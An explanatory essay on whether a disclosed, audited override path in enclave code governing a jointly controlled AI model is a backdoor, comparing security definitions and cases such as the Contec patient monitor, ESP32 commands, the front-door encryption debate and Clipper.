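# Whether a Disclosed Override in Audited Enclave Code Is a Backdoor

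## What an override path in enclave code is

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer where a program can run out of reach of the machine's owners and operators. Engineers use enclaves when parties who do not fully trust one another want to share something valuable, such as a private dataset or an AI model, under terms enforced by code they can all read. An override path is a part of that code that lets named people act, under stated conditions, without the consent the system normally requires. Engineers usually include one for emergencies, such as a lost key or a partner who has stopped responding.

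People disagree about whether such a path is a backdoor. The word suggests secret access, and anyone can read this path in the published source, but it is still a way around the rules. The same question comes up for proposals to build usage rules into AI chips, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

### From source text to running code

Whoever runs a server can ordinarily read everything in its memory. They can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how enclave hardware guards against both. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who inspects the memory finds only ciphertext. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.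 The guarantee holds only if the manufacturer and the cloud provider do not collude.

As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. This short number changes if even one bit of the software changes, so it identifies exactly which code the enclave loaded.

Remote attestation lets someone far away check the measurement. The chip puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a private key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The remote party first sends a random number, which must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, so the remote party can encrypt data that only the enclave can decrypt. Anyone who entrusts data, a model or a decision to the enclave on this basis is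 a relying party.

A measurement alone shows that the enclave runs some fixed piece of software, but not which software. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary, and therefore the same measurement. A relying party can compile the published source, compute the expected measurement and compare it with the enclave's. It can also leave this work to others, because one honest person who rebuilds the code and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The security firm Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* notes, however, that in practice hardly anyone verifies these builds.

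Someone also has to read the source, because an enclave protects whatever code it runs, including bad code. If that code includes a remote login service, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change things. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) distinguishes reviewers who work for the code's owner, outside experts with special access, and the community at large. In a public audit, the reviewers publish their findings, and in the fullest form anyone may repeat their work. An audit also needs the other links in the trust chain. The same paper notes that Amazon published an audit of its Nitro enclave design, but that nothing in it technically guarantees that production machines match the design the auditors saw.

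Reviewers read the source, and rebuilders compile it and compute a measurement. The chip reports the measurement of what it actually loaded, and the relying party compares the two before sending anything. An override path is in the source and the binary, so it contributes to the measurement like any other code. Within the limits of builds and attestation, a relying party can therefore check that the path it read about is the path the machine loaded, so disclosure can mean more here than a line in a privacy policy.

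### Two organisations and one model

Suppose that Organisation A and Organisation B jointly control an AI model. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay encrypted, and only an enclave running the agreed code can decrypt them. A cloud company owns the machine. Every use of the model needs signatures from both A and B. The source is public, its build is reproducible, and it contains two exceptions:

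- Any 3 of 5 named trustees may shut the model down.
- If one organisation is silent for 30 days, 3 of 5 trustees may approve a code upgrade.

"3 of 5" is a k-of-n threshold, a rule that an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n key holders. The trigger, the condition that opens the override path, is 30 days of silence.

In a normal request, A wants to run some safety tests. Both organisations ask the enclave for an attestation report and compare its measurement with the value they got by compiling the source themselves. A submits the tests with its signature. B reads them and, if it has no objection, signs too. The code checks both signatures against the public keys written into it, runs the tests and returns the results. A and B see the request and the results, but not the weights. The cloud company sees encrypted traffic, including its volume and timing. The trustees see nothing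 and have no role in the request.

Now three trustees learn of a dangerous fault in the model. Each signs a shutdown order containing a fresh number from the enclave, so that nobody can reuse an old signature. Once the code has counted valid signatures from three different trustees, it stops accepting requests. A and B notice that the service has stopped. If the code also writes each use of the path to a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed, they can see which trustees signed. The trustees can see that their order took effect, but they cannot see weights, requests or results, or make the model do anything. The measurement stays the same because the shutdown code was there from the start.

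An override path limited to a fixed list of actions is a bounded override. It adds less power than one might think, because whoever runs the machine can already cut its electricity. In the joint enclave that Trask and colleagues built, the party that launched it had only one special privilege, turning it off.

The upgrade is harder because the code must verify that enough time has really passed, for example that B's last signed message arrived 30 days ago. Enclaves have historically measured time unreliably. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) noted that a hostile operating system could delay replies from the timer that Intel's enclaves relied on, so an enclave could establish only the minimum time that had passed. That would be enough for a 30-day rule, but Intel's server chips had no such timer then. Newer hardware is better. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025),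 a white paper revised in October 2026, describes a counter on AMD chips that the machine's operator cannot influence and that the enclave compares with an authenticated clock when it starts.

The code must also verify that B is really silent, because A or the cloud company might block B's messages to fake its disappearance. Zhang and colleagues have the other parties post a challenge on a public blockchain, where the missing party can answer even if its partners don't want it to. If no answer appears within a set number of blocks, that counts as proof of absence. The two-organisation code would need a similar check, or whoever controls the network could trigger the override.

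After the trigger fires, the trustees read the new source, compile it and sign its measurement. The old code checks for three signatures, then gives an enclave with the new measurement the key to the weights. Real systems work similarly. Lit Protocol, for example, is a company that runs a key-management network. According to its *Upgrade governance* documentation, its key service releases keys only to enclaves whose hash is on an approved list. A group of signers must approve each addition to the list, and deploying the new code is a separate step.

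At its next attestation check, A sees an unfamiliar measurement, and its software will not connect until A accepts the new value. B sees the same if it comes back. The trustees see the new source code but not the weights, unless the new code shows them the weights. The new code could do that because upgrade power is the authority to replace the enclave's code, and the replacement may drop the two-signature rule, the trustee rules or anything else. A's refusal to connect protects only what A has not yet sent, and the weights have already moved.

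### Why anyone would want one

Requiring every party's signature protects best against theft but worst against accidental loss, because nobody can use the asset again if one party loses its key. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4 million bitcoin, then worth around $26 billion, had become unusable because of lost keys, compared with some 980,000 stolen from exchanges. They also mention $150 million frozen or destroyed by a bug in the Parity shared wallet. They propose lowering the number of required signatures only when a party is provably gone. If three partners must all sign and one disappears, two of the three signatures become enough, because a risk of theft is better than certain loss.

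With two parties, that remedy fails. If B disappears and the threshold drops to one, A has sole control, which joint control was meant to prevent. This is why the design includes trustees. But trustees create another problem, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with a group of four that acts by majority, so that three must agree. If one member vanishes and the group switches to a majority of the remaining three, each of them loses the power to block a decision alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that a rule change never take a power away from a party who is still present. The upgrade exception fails this test because, when B is silent, the trustees can act without A's signature even though A is still present. A designer could add that requirement, but A could then block a repair.

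The exception resolves a deadlock only when an organisation has gone bankrupt, lost its key or stopped replying. An organisation that regularly replies with a refusal keeps its veto indefinitely.

A fault may call for shutting the model down or repairing it. Either organisation can already halt new uses of the model by declining to sign, so the trustees' shutdown power matters mainly when both want to carry on, or when a task they have approved is still running. Repair requires new code, which has a new measurement. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), guidance from an industry body, notes that an operator's obligations may require it to patch serious vulnerabilities everywhere by a fixed and sometimes tight deadline. Its recommended procedure accepts both the old and new measurements during the changeover, then removes the old one, or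 the new one if the upgrade goes wrong. If B is gone and the code has no override path, nobody can begin that procedure, so the parties must either stop using the model or keep running it with a known vulnerability they cannot fix.

Some builders of shared enclave systems have accepted this reasoning and documented the result. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, software for running services that several organisations govern together, has a recovery procedure for failed networks. According to Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery*, members must vote to accept the recovered network and submit their shares of a recovery secret, and operators can look up how many times a service has gone through the procedure. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) lists disaster recovery and live code updates among the features that Microsoft's commercial services rely on.

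### Enclaves in AI services today

By contrast, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 design for the servers that handle iPhone AI requests too large for the phone, excludes any privileged interface that would let staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during an outage. Apple reasons that emergency access is exceptionally hard to limit while someone is using it, and that criminals target administrators' credentials to gain that access. In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, as its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes.

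The case is a weaker counterexample than it looks. These servers delete a user's data after replying, so if one dies, someone loses an answer, not a jointly owned model. Apple also keeps sole control over upgrades, because its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. The restraint on Apple is publicity, since the devices also require the software's measurement to appear in a public log.

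WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises messages and suggests replies, is somewhere in between. The phone checks the enclave's measurement against a log that an outside company, Cloudflare, maintains. Meta has disabled remote login in production, but its operators keep a narrow diagnostic service whose code is part of the measured image, so a researcher can examine what it allows. Meta also publishes a revocation list every three hours, which phones use to reject withdrawn software, and has committed that it would consider switching the service off if a flaw weakened its guarantees and no fix was near. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the source and found no way to use user data for other purposes. It added that fully verifiable transparency would require every file and binary to be open source and attested, but Meta keeps its models and system prompts private.

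Neither service is under joint control. The closest match to the two-organisation example is a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave that ran code only after both sides had approved it. The setup hid the test questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. However, Trask and colleagues report that some of Google's proprietary code stayed closed to inspection, which the evaluator AVERI knew and accepted.

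### Known, agreed to, and accurate

Three questions about an override path are easy to confuse. One is whether the relying parties know that it exists. Publishing the code makes it possible for them to know, but everyone who depends on the code may still be unaware of a clause on line 9,000 of a public repository.

Another question is whether the parties affected by the override agreed to it. A and B may both have approved the trustees' powers, while a hospital that sends patient records through the model never did. The hospital may have read all of the code and objected to the override.

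Even a disclosed override can do more than its developers described. Suppose everyone knows about the shutdown path and has consented to a rule that three of five trustees must sign, but the code counts three valid signatures without checking that they come from different trustees. One trustee could then shut down the model by signing three times.

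## What the word "backdoor" means

Security glossaries disagree about whether a backdoor has to be secret. Some make secrecy part of the definition, so an override path in published code can hardly qualify. Others define a backdoor as a route around the normal rules, so publishing the code doesn't affect whether the override is one.

### Undocumented, unusual or hidden

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *backdoor* in its glossary of security terms as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. NIST takes this definition from the 2015 glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, another US government body.

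Suppose that Organisations A and B publish their shared model's code with a manual that describes both of the trustees' powers, the shutdown and the 30-day upgrade. By NIST's definition, neither power is a backdoor, because both are documented. If only the source code discloses them, the answer depends on whether code counts as documentation. A programmer might say it does, because no documentation is more accurate, but a hospital administrator who relies on the service would probably disagree. The word "access" also matters, because trustees who approve an upgrade may gain access to the weights through the new code, while shutting the model down gives them no access.

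*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, defines the term more broadly. A back door gives access to a system resource by some route other than the usual procedure. It may be an accidental flaw or a mechanism that the system's creator or an intruder installed. It "usually is hidden or otherwise not well-known", so it doesn't have to be secret. The 30-day upgrade fits this definition because the developers installed it on purpose and it gets around the consent that the system normally requires. It probably fits even if it is documented, although someone could call a documented emergency procedure the usual procedure for emergencies. If every documented route were usual, every back door would be undocumented, and Shirey would have had little reason to write "usually".

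Shirey gives the term a second meaning in cryptography: a feature that makes it easy to break or circumvent the protection a system is designed to provide. An upgrade that follows the published rules arguably doesn't circumvent that protection, since the design included the trustees from the start. Ordinary usage is looser. The Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s, is still widely called a backdoor even though the government announced its means of access.

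The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, defines a *back door* as a hole in a system's security that designers or maintainers deliberately left in place. The definition doesn't require secrecy, and according to the entry, the reasons are not always sinister and a few back doors have become widely known. Shirey and the Jargon File both give the example of accounts that some manufacturers include for service technicians, which Shirey calls "hidden" and the Jargon File calls only "privileged".

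Whether the 30-day upgrade is a hole depends on what one thinks the system's security was for. If A wanted protection against losing the model when its partner disappears, the upgrade is part of that protection. A customer who chose the service because nobody could act without both organisations would consider the upgrade a hole.

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) makes secrecy part of the definition again. It defines a backdoor in a computer system as a hidden mechanism, built by developers, that can give undue privileges to users who know of it. It compares this to a concealed, unprotected entrance to a castle, which lets anyone who knows about it walk past the fortifications. The definition includes unintentional cases, such as a debugging login that someone forgot to remove.

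Their example is an altered version of sudo, a Unix command that lets an authorised user run a program as someone else. Sudo normally checks the user's password, but the altered version also accepts the phrase "let_me_in" from anyone and overrides the result of that check. If somebody published those lines, any reader could take over any machine that runs them. Publishing the trustees' path has no such effect, because a reader who knows the rule still cannot produce three trustees' signatures. This difference matters in practice, but it cannot define a backdoor by itself, because an attacker could also hide a path that only the attacker's own key opens.

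Kokkonis and colleagues also give "undue" a workable meaning. They sort inputs into families that a program's specification treats alike. Wrong passwords form one family and should all have similar effects, so one that opens a session is suspicious. Orders signed by three trustees would form a separate family with its own effect. If the specification describes that effect, the privilege is not undue.

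### Four versions of one system

A definition from 2018 is more exact. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, start from the idea of a deliberate construct that the implementer knows about, the user does not, and that undermines the security the user believes the system has. To make this precise, they describe a system as a finite-state machine, which is a list of states the system can be in and rules for moving between them. They write it as

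θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ)

where S is the set of states, i the initial state, F the set of final states and Σ the set of conditions that can cause a move. The function δ: S × Σ → S gives the next state for each combination of state and condition. In the two-organisation example, one state might be "waiting for a request". The condition "valid signatures from A and B" moves the enclave from there to "running the tests".

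Any real system has several such machines, because people have different ideas of what it does:

- The developer's machine is the system as its developer understands it.
- The actual machine is the system as it really runs.
- The expected machine is the system as a user imagines it.
- The reverse-engineered machine is what an analyst knows after taking the program apart. It begins as the expected machine, and the analyst adds each state and move that the analysis turns up.

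Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four components and argue that it needs all of them to work. The input source is where the activating data comes from, such as a network connection or a clock. The trigger is the check that the data must satisfy. The payload is whatever the program does after the trigger to reach a privileged state. In the privileged state, someone has powers that the normal rules deny them.

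The 30-day upgrade has all four components. Its input sources are the clock and the network connection that carries signed messages. Its trigger is 30 days without a message from B, and three trustees must also have signed the new measurement. Its payload is the code that gives the new enclave the key to the weights. In the privileged state, software that the trustees chose controls the model. The shutdown path has the same components, but its privileged state is much weaker.

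Structure alone therefore cannot distinguish an override path from a backdoor. Thomas and Francillon also require a backdoor to be at least partly present in the developer's machine and the actual machine, but absent from the expected one. Standard privileged access, such as an administrator's login, is present in all four machines.

### Whose expectations count

Although the definition refers to a single expected machine, Thomas and Francillon write that "different users of the system will assume different EFSMs", their abbreviation for expected machines. In the two-organisation example, A, B and the trustees all know about the upgrade, so for them it is standard privileged access. But if the hospital whose patient records go through the model has read only a summary in which both organisations must approve every use, the upgrade is missing from its expected machine. For the hospital, the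 upgrade is then a backdoor, even though the code and its measurement are the same.

On this definition, an override is a backdoor only to particular users, just as a person is a stranger only to particular people. To get a single verdict, one has to choose a user. If the least informed user is chosen, almost every system contains backdoors, because few people know all of its administrative functions. Choosing the best informed user means that a developer can stop any override from counting as a backdoor by publishing it, as long as one expert finds and understands it.

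A more useful choice is a careful customer who has read the documents that came with the service but not the source code. Thomas and Francillon don't propose this, but it fits their scheme and is close to NIST's "undocumented". It would also give A and B the definite task of describing the override in the documents the hospital receives.

Even then, "expect" can refer to what someone predicts or to what they are entitled to. One real case that Thomas and Francillon analyse is a D-Link router that let anyone into its settings if their browser identified itself with a particular string, which includes "joelbackdoor" when read backwards. A researcher published this in 2013, so someone who buys the router now may know about the bypass. If expectation means prediction, that buyer expects the bypass and the definition no longer counts it as a backdoor, though hardly anyone would agree. The buyer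 still feels entitled to a login page that keeps strangers out. If expectation means entitlement, publishing the code settles little until one knows what the parties agreed to.

### Planted flaws that look like mistakes

Nobody writes a 30-day trustee rule by accident, but intention is much harder to establish with flaws. Thomas and Francillon sort flaws by how the program gets from the trigger to the payload. The move is explicit if it is an ordinary branch in the code, such as the one that accepts "let_me_in". It is non-explicit if someone has to make the program malfunction, for example by sending so much text that it overflows into neighbouring memory and diverts the program.

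They classify any backdoor with an explicit move as intentional. One without an explicit move is an accidental vulnerability if nothing suggests that anyone meant it, or a deniable backdoor if there are non-technical reasons to suspect intent. Nobody can tell these two apart by technical evidence alone, so an investigator has to look elsewhere, for example at the version history, to see who made the change and whether they had a legitimate reason.

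Thomas and Francillon found explicit moves in all eleven real products they surveyed, and they conclude too quickly that the implementers should be held accountable. One product, a Western Digital storage device, logged in a visitor as administrator if a small file from the visitor's own browser identified the visitor as one. A careless programmer could have written that explicit branch without meaning to let anyone in.

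The same problem affects the faulty shutdown code that lets one trustee sign three times. The program reaches the shutdown through an ordinary branch, so the rule would classify this as an intentional backdoor, even though a programmer could easily forget to check who signed. A malicious programmer could also omit the check on purpose and claim to have forgotten it. This is one of the simpler forms of underhanded code, which is source written to look correct while doing something else. Although everyone expects the shutdown path to exist, nobody expects that one trustee can trigger it alone.

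### Whose interest the code serves

The definitions so far don't depend on who benefits. Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2018) make this central in *Facets of Software Doping*, where they call software doped if its manufacturer has included hidden functionality that intentionally favours some party against the interest of society or of the licensee, the customer with the right to use it. A common example is a printer that refuses a compatible ink cartridge from another brand. A more serious one is Volkswagen's engine software, which controlled exhaust emissions properly only when the car seemed to be in a laboratory test.

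A disclosed override is not doping, because it is not hidden. But disclosure does not settle whose interests the override serves. A printer that rejects other brands' cartridges still serves the manufacturer at the customer's expense, even if the restriction is printed on the box. When trustees shut down a dangerous model, the public benefits. It is less clear who benefits from an upgrade, because if three trustees are close to A, a month's silence from B could give A effective control of a model that B partly owns. Publishing the rule tells B about this risk but does not reduce it.

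Barthe and colleagues also found intention hard to judge. In 2016, for example, an Apple update disabled iPhones that unauthorised shops had repaired, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a fault. Barthe and colleagues therefore tried to define clean software by its behaviour alone. Their first version requires a program to give the same output for the same input under every standard setting, such as every compatible cartridge, and a contract defines which settings are standard. They then relaxed this to cover only inputs that comply with a standard, so that a manufacturer could add features outside it. But Volkswagen's software would pass this version, because it behaved well in the standard test. Their last version therefore also covers inputs within a "reasonable distance" of the standard ones, and the contract has to specify that distance.

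For the two organisations, the published rules could serve as the contract. A shutdown signed by three different trustees would then comply, while one signed three times by the same trustee would break the rules regardless of what the programmer intended. The Volkswagen case is also a warning about testing. A tester who submits only ordinary requests signed by A and B will never see what the code does after 30 days of silence.

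### An address printed in the manual

Two public disputes in 2025 show how much the definition matters. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), examines the software of a Chinese-made monitor that displays hospital patients' vital signs. All three versions that CISA examined contain the same routine, which turns on the monitor's network connection, contacts a fixed internet address and copies any files it finds there over the monitor's own programs. When the monitor starts up, it also sends patient data to that address, which belonged to a university with no apparent connection to the manufacturer. CISA's researchers saw monitors try to reach the university but never saw one succeed.

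CISA thought it very unlikely that the routine was simply a way of delivering updates. The routine did not check that the files were genuine or keep a record of versions, so a hospital could not know what software it was running. The agency also noted that a bare numerical address offers some deniability, because a domain name would have left a formal record linking it to the server. The report's text was more cautious than its title, describing something that "resembles a reverse backdoor", meaning that the device connects to an outside server instead of waiting for someone to connect to it.

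The security company Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and found the same copying routine. But Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that this was most likely an insecure design. The manufacturer had printed the address in its manuals and told hospitals to assign it to their own central server, so a monitor set up as instructed would fetch updates from within the hospital. On this account, the manufacturer's mistake was to choose a public internet address that belonged to someone else instead of one reserved for private networks. If a hospital set up its network differently, the monitor would look for updates on the internet. Claroty's researchers had demonstrated the danger in 2022, when they impersonated the address and took control of a monitor.

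The manual is good evidence against a secret plan to collect patient data, but weaker evidence that hospitals knew what the monitor could do. Claroty shows that the manual included the address but cites no passage disclosing that the monitor would replace its own programs with any files it found there. A technician could have typed in the address without learning this. A and B could create the same problem if their manual named the five trustees without mentioning that the trustees can replace the code.

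CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, revised on 25 February, still labels the routine "Hidden Functionality (Backdoor)", but describes it as something that "could serve as a backdoor". It also lists a related flaw that Claroty had reported, under "Hidden Functionality" alone. The label comes from a catalogue of software weaknesses run by MITRE, a US non-profit. MITRE's *Hidden Functionality* covers functions that are undocumented, outside the specification and not accessible through an interface obvious to users. According to CISA's advisory, the routine starts when someone tries to update the monitor from the user menu. That menu is a fairly obvious interface, although the source of the files is not at all obvious.

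### Commands missing from the documentation

In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had "detected a backdoor in the ESP32", a cheap chip that connects household devices to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Slashdot's *Undocumented 'Backdoor' Found In Chinese Bluetooth Chip Used By a Billion Devices* preserves that wording. According to Tarlogic's *ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases*, the researchers had found 29 undocumented commands, some of which gave access to the chip's internals. They did so by reverse engineering files that the manufacturer, Espressif, had published for developers, so the code containing the commands was already public, though only in machine-readable form.

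Other researchers quickly objected. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) reported Xeno Kovah's view that "backdoor" went far beyond what Tarlogic had discovered. On 9 March, Tarlogic added a note to its announcement calling "hidden feature" a more appropriate term, although a subheading on the same page still says the chip has a backdoor.

The main objection was that the commands gave nobody any new power. Jain (2025), in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, gave Espressif's case that the commands help developers find faults by letting them read and change memory and send Bluetooth packets. In most products, the only software that can issue them already runs on the chip with full control of its memory and radio. Moore (2025), in *social @ 2025-03-10*, called the claim overblown for the same reason. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the commands don't provide entry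 to a privileged state, because anyone who can use them is already in one.

Jain acknowledged an exception for products that use the ESP32 only as a radio for another computer, which sends it commands over a cable. An attacker who has taken over that computer, or who can reach the cable, could use the debugging commands to interfere with the chip. Whether the commands are dangerous therefore depends on the product.

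Espressif promised to document all its manufacturer-specific commands and to remove access to the debugging ones. Its *Security Advisory Follow Up Updates and Fixes Regarding ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands* (2025) confirms that an update now disables the debugging commands. If the company had documented these commands and left them active, they would no longer have met NIST's definition in any product, but an attacker on the attached computer could still have done just as much damage.

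Official labels don't settle what counts as a backdoor either. GCVE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), a public vulnerability record, lists the ESP32 commands as Hidden Functionality, the same category that CISA used for the patient monitor. Yet whoever controlled a remote address could take over the monitor, whereas the ESP32 commands gave an attacker nothing new in most products.

The trustees' two paths also differ in how much new power they give. A shutdown adds little, since the cloud company can already stop the model, but an upgrade lets the trustees do something that none of A, B or the cloud company can do alone.

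The table shows how each definition applies to the upgrade and the two disputed products, assuming that the published documents describe the upgrade and that the ESP32 is set up as usual, with no second computer attached.

| Definition of a backdoor, or of doping | 30-day upgrade | Contec monitor | ESP32 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: undocumented access | No | Disputed, since the manual gave the address | No, because nobody gains access |
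| Shirey: access by an unusual route | Yes | Yes | Yes, if read literally |
| Jargon File: hole left on purpose | Yes, if a way around B's consent is a hole | Only if the manufacturer meant it | No, deliberate but hardly a hole |
| Kokkonis and colleagues: hidden, with undue privileges | No | Depends on how much the manual revealed | No, because they add no privileges |
| Thomas and Francillon: absent from the expected machine | Only for users who don't know of it | For hospitals that did not expect the overwriting | No, because they add no privileged state |
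| Barthe and colleagues: hidden, favouring one party | No | Unproven | No |

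## The argument that any extra door is dangerous, disclosed or not

Some security experts think it hardly matters which of these definitions is right. They argue that every extra way into a system is dangerous, whether or not its builders disclose it. The best-known version of this argument concerns police access to encrypted data.

In October 2014 James Comey, then FBI director, spoke at the Brookings Institution about evidence that investigators could not read even with a court order. Apple had just made encryption the default on iPhones, and Google had announced that Android would follow. In *Going Dark*, Comey (2014) denied asking for a back door: "We want to use the front door, with clarity and transparency". He meant access that companies would build openly and police would use under court orders. He argued that attackers will exploit any weakness they find, so companies should plan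 for interception when they design a product instead of patching it in later. He also wanted legislation to hold all communication providers to the same standard.

Comey gave another reason when asked what he meant by a front door, as Jeffrey Vagle and Matt Blaze report in Just Security's *Security “Front Doors” vs. “Back Doors”* (2014). He said people smarter than him had told him that any door might tempt someone to pick its lock, but that a flaw is much less likely to go unnoticed if the door is built transparently.

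A and B could say the same about their trustees' powers, and with better reason, because anyone can read the code, whereas Comey had no design to show. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) complained that his speech was the closest law enforcement had come to stating its requirements, and that it was too incomplete for experts to analyse.

### Why critics saw no difference

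Vagle and Blaze called the distinction between front and back doors "purely semantic". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier endorsed their view a few days later. Schneier (2015), in *Glenn Greenwald Debates Keith Alexander*, returned to the subject after Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had also asked for a front door. Put together, the critics' argument runs as follows:

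1. An access mechanism makes a system more complex.
2. Complexity brings flaws that attackers can exploit.
3. The mechanism lets a third party reach data whatever the data's owner intends.
4. Publishing the design changes none of this.
5. A front door and a back door therefore do not differ in kind.

Schneier makes the point about intentions, and Vagle and Blaze make the points about complexity and publication. Vagle and Blaze add that the cryptographers who fought similar proposals in the 1990s objected to the door itself, and that secrecy of design was never their main complaint, since no sensible cryptographer would rely on a secret design. Schneier's version is slightly more careful, because he says only that the two doors are the same "technologically".

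### More code and more ways in

The claim about complexity applies to the two-organisation system, but much more to the upgrade than to the shutdown. The shutdown does little more than check three trustees' signatures. The upgrade also has to time B's silence, prove that the silence is real, and give another enclave the key to the weights. Most of these steps depend on something outside the enclave that an attacker could interfere with.

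Leaving out the upgrade might not simplify the whole arrangement, though. If A and B fear losing the model, they may keep a spare copy of the weights on another server, where neither attestation nor published code protects it. This gives some support to Comey's point about planning ahead, since a path inside the measured code is easier to examine than one improvised outside it.

The claim that complexity always makes a system less secure is more doubtful. In a comment on Schneier's *More Crypto Wars II*, a reader calling himself Skeptical objected that two-factor login, such as a password plus a code from a phone, is more complex than a password alone but also safer. Another reader replied that the danger comes from programming mistakes, and that a program gets harder to prove correct as it grows.

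Neither reader mentioned a weakness in the two-factor example. A second factor reduces the number of ways in by adding a condition that everyone must meet, whereas an override increases it by offering an alternative to the existing conditions. Even if the code has no mistakes, a thief who previously needed the keys of both A and B can now use the keys of three trustees instead.

How much this matters depends on how well people guard their keys. Suppose that a thief has probability p of stealing any particular key in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The probability of getting both organisations' keys is p². The probability of getting at least three of the trustees' five keys is

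10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 1%, the thief has a 0.01% chance of getting both organisations' keys and about a 0.001% chance of getting enough trustees' keys, so the trustees raise the risk by about a tenth. If p is 10%, the chances are 1% and 0.86%, so the trustees nearly double the risk. For the upgrade, the thief would also need B to stay silent for 30 days.

These figures probably understate the risk. Thefts are not independent if all five trustees store their keys on the same kind of device and someone finds a flaw in it. A thief could also gain more from the trustees' keys. The keys of A and B would let a thief run the model but not see the weights, whereas three trustees' keys could, after 30 days of silence, be enough to install code that releases the weights.

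### What made police access so dangerous

Past experience with access mechanisms mostly supports the critics. Abelson and colleagues were fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze and Schneier. Many of them had also worked on a 1997 study of key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps copies of encryption keys for the police. Every openly proposed escrow system they knew of at the time had major, exploitable flaws. They also report that the NSA tested telephone switches built to meet wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one submitted. The result is striking, but they don't say how switches without a wiretapping function would have done in the same tests.

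Their general case against what they call exceptional access is that it would reverse good security practice, add complexity and create concentrated targets for attackers. How far each objection applies to A and B depends on details that differ between a police mandate and a joint system.

Good practice, for example, includes forward secrecy, which means deleting each encryption key right after use so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Police want to read old messages, so somebody has to keep a key that opens them. The key to the weights has to last anyway, because the enclave needs it whenever it starts. The enclave doesn't need to keep the hospital's patient records, and if it deletes them after each reply, an upgrade cannot expose old records, though the new code could start keeping new ones.

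Good practice also includes authenticated encryption, which uses one key both to keep a message secret and to prove that nobody has altered it. Abelson and colleagues point out that a third party who gets this key can forge messages as well as read them. The trustees' upgrade doesn't allow quite the same deception, because the new code has a new measurement, and anyone who checks it can tell that the code has changed.

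A general mandate would be more complex than A and B's arrangement, because it would involve police forces in many countries and hundreds of thousands of developers, while A and B have one program and five trustees. Police also normally use such access secretly, which makes it hard to test. A and B can openly rehearse a shutdown or an upgrade on a copy with dummy weights.

The difference is greatest for concentrated targets. Engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues argue that police need access too quickly for this to be practical. The upgrade's 30-day wait gives the trustees time to fetch a key from a safe, so they can follow normal practice. A shutdown is more urgent, so they need those keys close at hand, but a thief who stole three of them could only interrupt the service. It would make sense to give each trustee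 separate keys for the two powers.

Much of the danger that Abelson and colleagues describe thus comes from speed, secrecy and scale. A and B can avoid most of that danger, but five extra people will still hold keys worth stealing.

### Clipper: a public override in a secret chip

The US government had tried something like a front door twenty years before Comey's speech. In April 1993 the White House announced what NIST described as a voluntary programme to encrypt phone calls so that authorised agencies could still decrypt them. It used a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, which contained Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that in 1992 his employer, AT&T, had announced a phone encryption device with an ordinary cipher. The government worried that criminals would use it and persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper.

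NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) explains how the override worked. At the start of each call, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field along with the encrypted conversation. If KS is the key for that call, KU a key unique to the chip and KF a key shared by a whole family of chips, the field was roughly

field = encrypt with KF [chip's identifier, (KS encrypted with KU), authenticator]

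The authenticator was a pattern that let the receiving chip check that nobody had changed or replaced the field. The chip would not decrypt a call without a valid field, so users couldn't leave the field out.

To listen to a call, police first had to intercept it together with its field. A special decoder used KF to reveal the chip's identifier and the encrypted call key. The police then gave two escrow agents the identifier and proof of legal authority for the wiretap. Each agent held one component of KU, and both were needed to reconstruct it (a 2-of-2 threshold). The police could then use KU to recover the call key, KS, and decrypt the call.

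Anyone could therefore read who was allowed to use the override and on what condition. But the standard only named the cipher and the method of creating the field, without describing either, and it required the chip to resist reverse engineering. Buyers knew the override existed but could not inspect it, the reverse of the hospital's position.

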